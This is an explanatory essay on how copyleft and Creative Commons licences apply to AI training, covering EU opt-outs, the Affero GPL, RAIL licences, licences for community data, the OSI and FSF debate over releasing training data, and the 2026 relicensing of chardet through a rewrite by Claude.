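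A published dataset is different because it contains the works themselves. Whoever shares it has to pass on the ShareAlike terms for those works, even if they made only technical changes when preparing them. Szkalej and Senftleben add that if the publisher drops the terms, a developer who uses the dataset may be unable to show lawful access, which the EU's exceptions for text and data mining require. That could matter a good deal, because Jewitt and colleagues found that such terms were rarely carried over from dataset to model.

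The third difficulty is that the licence, by its own terms, does not apply where a copyright exception does. A company that trains under Article 4 of the EU directive therefore has no ShareAlike duty. It can also train a commercial model on pictures released under a NonCommercial licence, which the photographers probably did not expect.

### When does a condition have any force?

The parser's author might let a developer train on her code only if the developer publishes the model. Whether this condition matters depends on where the training happens and who does it.

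| Situation | Does the developer need her permission? | Effect of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States, training is fair use | No | None without a contract |
| United States, training isn't fair use | Yes | Training without meeting it infringes |
| EU company, no valid opt-out | No | None without a contract |
| EU company, valid opt-out | Yes | Training without meeting it infringes |
| EU research organisation covered by Article 3 | No | None, and a contract can't remove the exception |

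Szkalej and Senftleben suggest using the opt-out as a bargaining tool. A copyright holder would reserve her rights under Article 4, then permit training by any developer that promises to release its model under ShareAlike terms. The developer must also require everyone who receives the model to pass the terms on to users. Users might, for example, have to accept the terms before a chatbot would answer. Because the duty would come from a contract, it would apply even if neither the model nor its output contained protected material.

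The reservation would probably have to be separate from the Creative Commons licence. If it were a clause of the licence, a developer could argue that the exception made the whole licence inapplicable, including the reservation.

The chain of contracts is also weaker than copyleft. Copyright binds everyone who copies a program, while a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If one company passes on the model without the terms, the author may have a claim against that company, but the next recipient never agreed to them. If a developer rejects the terms and trains on her work anyway, the copies it makes for training infringe her copyright, but that still may not give her a right to the finished model.

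An author who can't opt out, or whose opt-out has no legal effect, has to get the AI developer's agreement some other way. She could require visitors to accept her terms before they download the code, but free software spreads by copying, so a developer could get it from someone who had already downloaded it. The Vizio case also suggests that an American court would be more likely to enforce a promise to publish something than a promise not to copy.

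Some proposals would ban training instead of setting conditions on it. *Are ChatGPT and Other Similar Systems the Modern Lernaean Hydras of AI?* (2023) contains a revised MIT licence that forbids training without the copyright holder's permission. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) proposes adding a "no train" element to the Creative Commons licences. Neither ban would have any effect where the law allows training without a licence, although a machine-readable version might serve as an opt-out in the EU.

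A ban also has drawbacks. The revised MIT licence would no longer be a free software licence, because free software allows use for any purpose. In *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a Creative Commons presentation, Hollich (2026) warns that restrictive licences can hinder human users most of all.

### Models offered as a service

Even if a model were a derivative work of GPL code, a developer that kept it on its own servers might not have to release any source code, because the GPL requires this only of those who distribute copies. Software companies had already used this gap to run modified GPL programs as web services without sharing their changes. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum recalls in *Welcome diverse approaches to training data* that earlier copyleft licences were written without such services in mind.

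Section 13 of the Affero GPL requires anyone who modifies a program covered by the licence and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. If a coding assistant's servers ran a modified copy of an Affero-licensed parser, its users could ask for that copy's source. Training a model on the parser would trigger section 13 only if the model counted as a modified version of the parser.

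inno3 has tackled a narrower case, in which a copyleft program includes a model as one of its parts. A user who receives the program's source code but only the model's weights can't fully modify it. inno3 compares the weights to compiled code and has drafted a note that copyright holders can attach to any copyleft licence. The note asks distributors for the architecture, weights, training code, settings and instructions for retraining. They must also supply the training data or describe it well enough for a skilled person to assemble an equivalent set.

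The note states how the copyright holders interpret the licence's existing duty to provide source code. It doesn't change the licence, and a judge could reject the interpretation. The Linux kernel's copyright holders make a similar statement, that ordinary programs making normal system calls are not derivative works. Companies have relied on it for some thirty years without a court ruling. With an Affero-licensed program, the note could benefit people who use the program over a network, but it doesn't cover a separate model that the program calls through a public interface. The note was still a draft in June 2026.

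The Fair AI Public License, whose text is in ScanCode LicenseDB, counts further training of a licensed model as modifying it. Its definition of source code includes models but excludes training datasets. A company that fine-tunes a licensed model has clearly used the licensed work, so its use is harder to dispute than the use of one file in a web crawl. However, it is still uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights.

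### Licences that restrict use

Most licences written for AI regulate how people use a model, not whether they share it. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) typically let people use and change a model but ban uses such as spreading disinformation, creating malware or breaking the law. They resemble copyleft in that anyone who passes on the model must also pass on the bans, but they don't require anyone to publish source code or training data.

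*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL and similar licences accounted for 12.1% and open source licences for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since fewer than 40% of all the models had a licence. The best-known models under RAIL and similar licences include BLOOM, BigCode's StarCoder and Meta's Llama.

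McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of models under these licences probably is growing. But they also cite an earlier study in which the licences' share of models rose from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20% within 18 months. Unless the two studies counted differently, these licences have since lost share to open source ones.

The use bans in RAIL licences are very hard to enforce. A scanner might show that a product contains a RAIL-licensed model, but not that a customer is using it to write fake news. The GPL is easier to enforce because anyone who asks for the source code can tell if it is missing. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking compliance with the bans are "severely lacking" and suggest watermarks, model fingerprints and public complaint sites. They report no case in which a licensor enforced a ban.

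### Licences for communities' data

Other licences try to secure something in return for data. Chandrasekhar's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* describes the Nwulite Obodo licence, which the University of Pretoria created for datasets in African languages. Users in developing countries get the data free under ordinary ShareAlike terms. Users in wealthier countries have stricter sharing duties and must give something back, such as money, a partnership or technical knowledge. The Esethu licence, written for a collection of isiXhosa speech, also aims to return some of the benefit to the community that supplied the recordings.

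These licences deliberately depart from the GPL, which treats a student and a multinational alike. They may also be more likely to bind a developer than a licence on a public web page. Few large datasets exist for many African languages, so a community that controls the only good one can ask developers to sign an agreement before giving them the data. Szkalej and Senftleben similarly think their own scheme would succeed only if developers couldn't find good alternatives.

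No court is known to have enforced either licence, and there is no good count of the datasets that use them. The Allen Institute for AI's experience suggests that unusual terms can discourage users. The institute first released its Dolma dataset under its own ImpACT licence, which required people to report on what they built and provided for a public list of violators. Chandrasekhar says the institute switched to a more permissive licence after the community objected.

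### Must an open model include its training data?

The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, disagree about how much a developer must release. According to inno3, the foundation holds that a machine learning application is free only if its training code and training data are free too. The Software Freedom Conservancy holds a similar view.

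OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. It also requires detailed information about the training data, but not always the data itself. OSI's supporters point out that a free software author can normally redistribute everything in the program, whereas many countries let developers train on works they have no right to redistribute. Under the foundation's rule, a model trained legally on such works could never be free.

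OSI and the foundation disagree mainly about what counts as a model's source code. OSI's standard suits most people who adapt a model, because they train it further, which requires the weights but not the original data. The foundation's standard suits someone who wants to remove one author's work and retrain, or check whether the developer honoured an opt-out, because those tasks require the data or at least a complete list of it.

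mjbommar used his tiny model of GPL-licensed Linux code to attack a draft of the OSI definition, which the model fully satisfied. A standard for releasing models doesn't settle whether the developer had the right to release what is inside them.

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) proposes a stricter test, which would require developers to make a model's whole build reproducible. Copyleft assumed that anyone with the source code could build the program, but a language model's behaviour also depends on its data, settings, software tools and hardware. The Conservancy already applies a similar test when it tries to compile the source that a router maker sends. Rebuilding a large model would cost far more, but a vague description of the data would not pass the test.

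### The chardet rewrite

All these licences depend on a developer wanting the licensed work enough to accept its terms. In 2026 a dispute over a small Python library showed that a programmer might instead have an AI system write a replacement.

The library, chardet, works out which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim based it on code from Mozilla and released it in 2006 under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard, who later became its maintainer, wanted to add it to Python's standard library, but the LGPL prevented that. In 2021 he wrote that he had no way to change the licence. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite by Anthropic's Claude, under the MIT licence.

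Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense chardet. He argued that they had "ample exposure" to the original code, so this was not a clean-room rewrite (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). In a clean-room rewrite, programmers work from a description of what a program does and never see its code.

Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code. He had started with an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that a plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new version and the old one.

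The rewrite may not have been fully independent. Corbet notes that the programmer Simon Willison found that Claude had read some of the old source code during the work. Claude's training data also almost certainly included earlier versions of chardet. A low similarity score does not prove independence, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, and most people would still call it a derived work.

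Blanchard nevertheless has the stronger legal case on the evidence so far. Copyright covers the way a program is written, not what it does, and seeing someone's code doesn't by itself make new code an infringing copy. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said on 27 March that he saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material that survived from the old one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Hellwig's case against VMware failed for a similar lack of proof.

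Some of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the name chardet. He published the rewrite as the library's next version, so projects that updated also got the new licence. Corbet thought a separate library with the same functions would have caused much less trouble. He expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work.

### What cheap rewriting does to copyleft

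A company that wants to use a GPL program without sharing its own code has always been able to write a replacement. Copyleft gets much of its bargaining power from the cost of that replacement. Suppose a company would lose €50,000 by publishing its changes to a GPL component. It will probably comply if a replacement costs €200,000, but probably not if an AI system can write one for €2,000.

Rewriting some programs now takes much less work. Willison writes that clean-room rewriting used to take teams of engineers weeks or months, and that coding agents can now do a version of it in hours. Ronacher (2026), a Python programmer who had long wanted chardet under a different licence, describes a method that relies on a library's public interface and its tests. An AI system can keep revising its code until the tests pass. Publishing thorough tests, which is good practice, therefore makes a project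 easier to replace.

Large programs are still harder to replace. The Linux kernel supports a huge range of hardware and changes constantly, so a company that wrote its own replacement would have to keep up with those changes. Rewriting also doesn't excuse copies the company has already shipped. Router and television makers will probably keep using Linux, and enforcers can still ask them for the source code. Small libraries have less protection, and Corbet expects many more people to try what Blanchard did.

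The same tools could help free software programmers replace proprietary programs, but a copyleft licence on the resulting code may be unenforceable. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that in most countries only a natural person can be an author, with the United Kingdom and Ireland as exceptions. If nobody owns the copyright in code, nobody can require others to share their changes to it. This matters little to programmers who prefer the MIT licence, which already allows nearly everything, but those who prefer the GPL lose their only means of enforcing it.

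Hollich notes that the US Copyright Office decides case by case whether a person contributed enough to an AI-assisted work to qualify for copyright. A GPL project that accepts a lot of AI-written code would therefore benefit from recording which parts people wrote, because it may be able to enforce the licence only for those parts.
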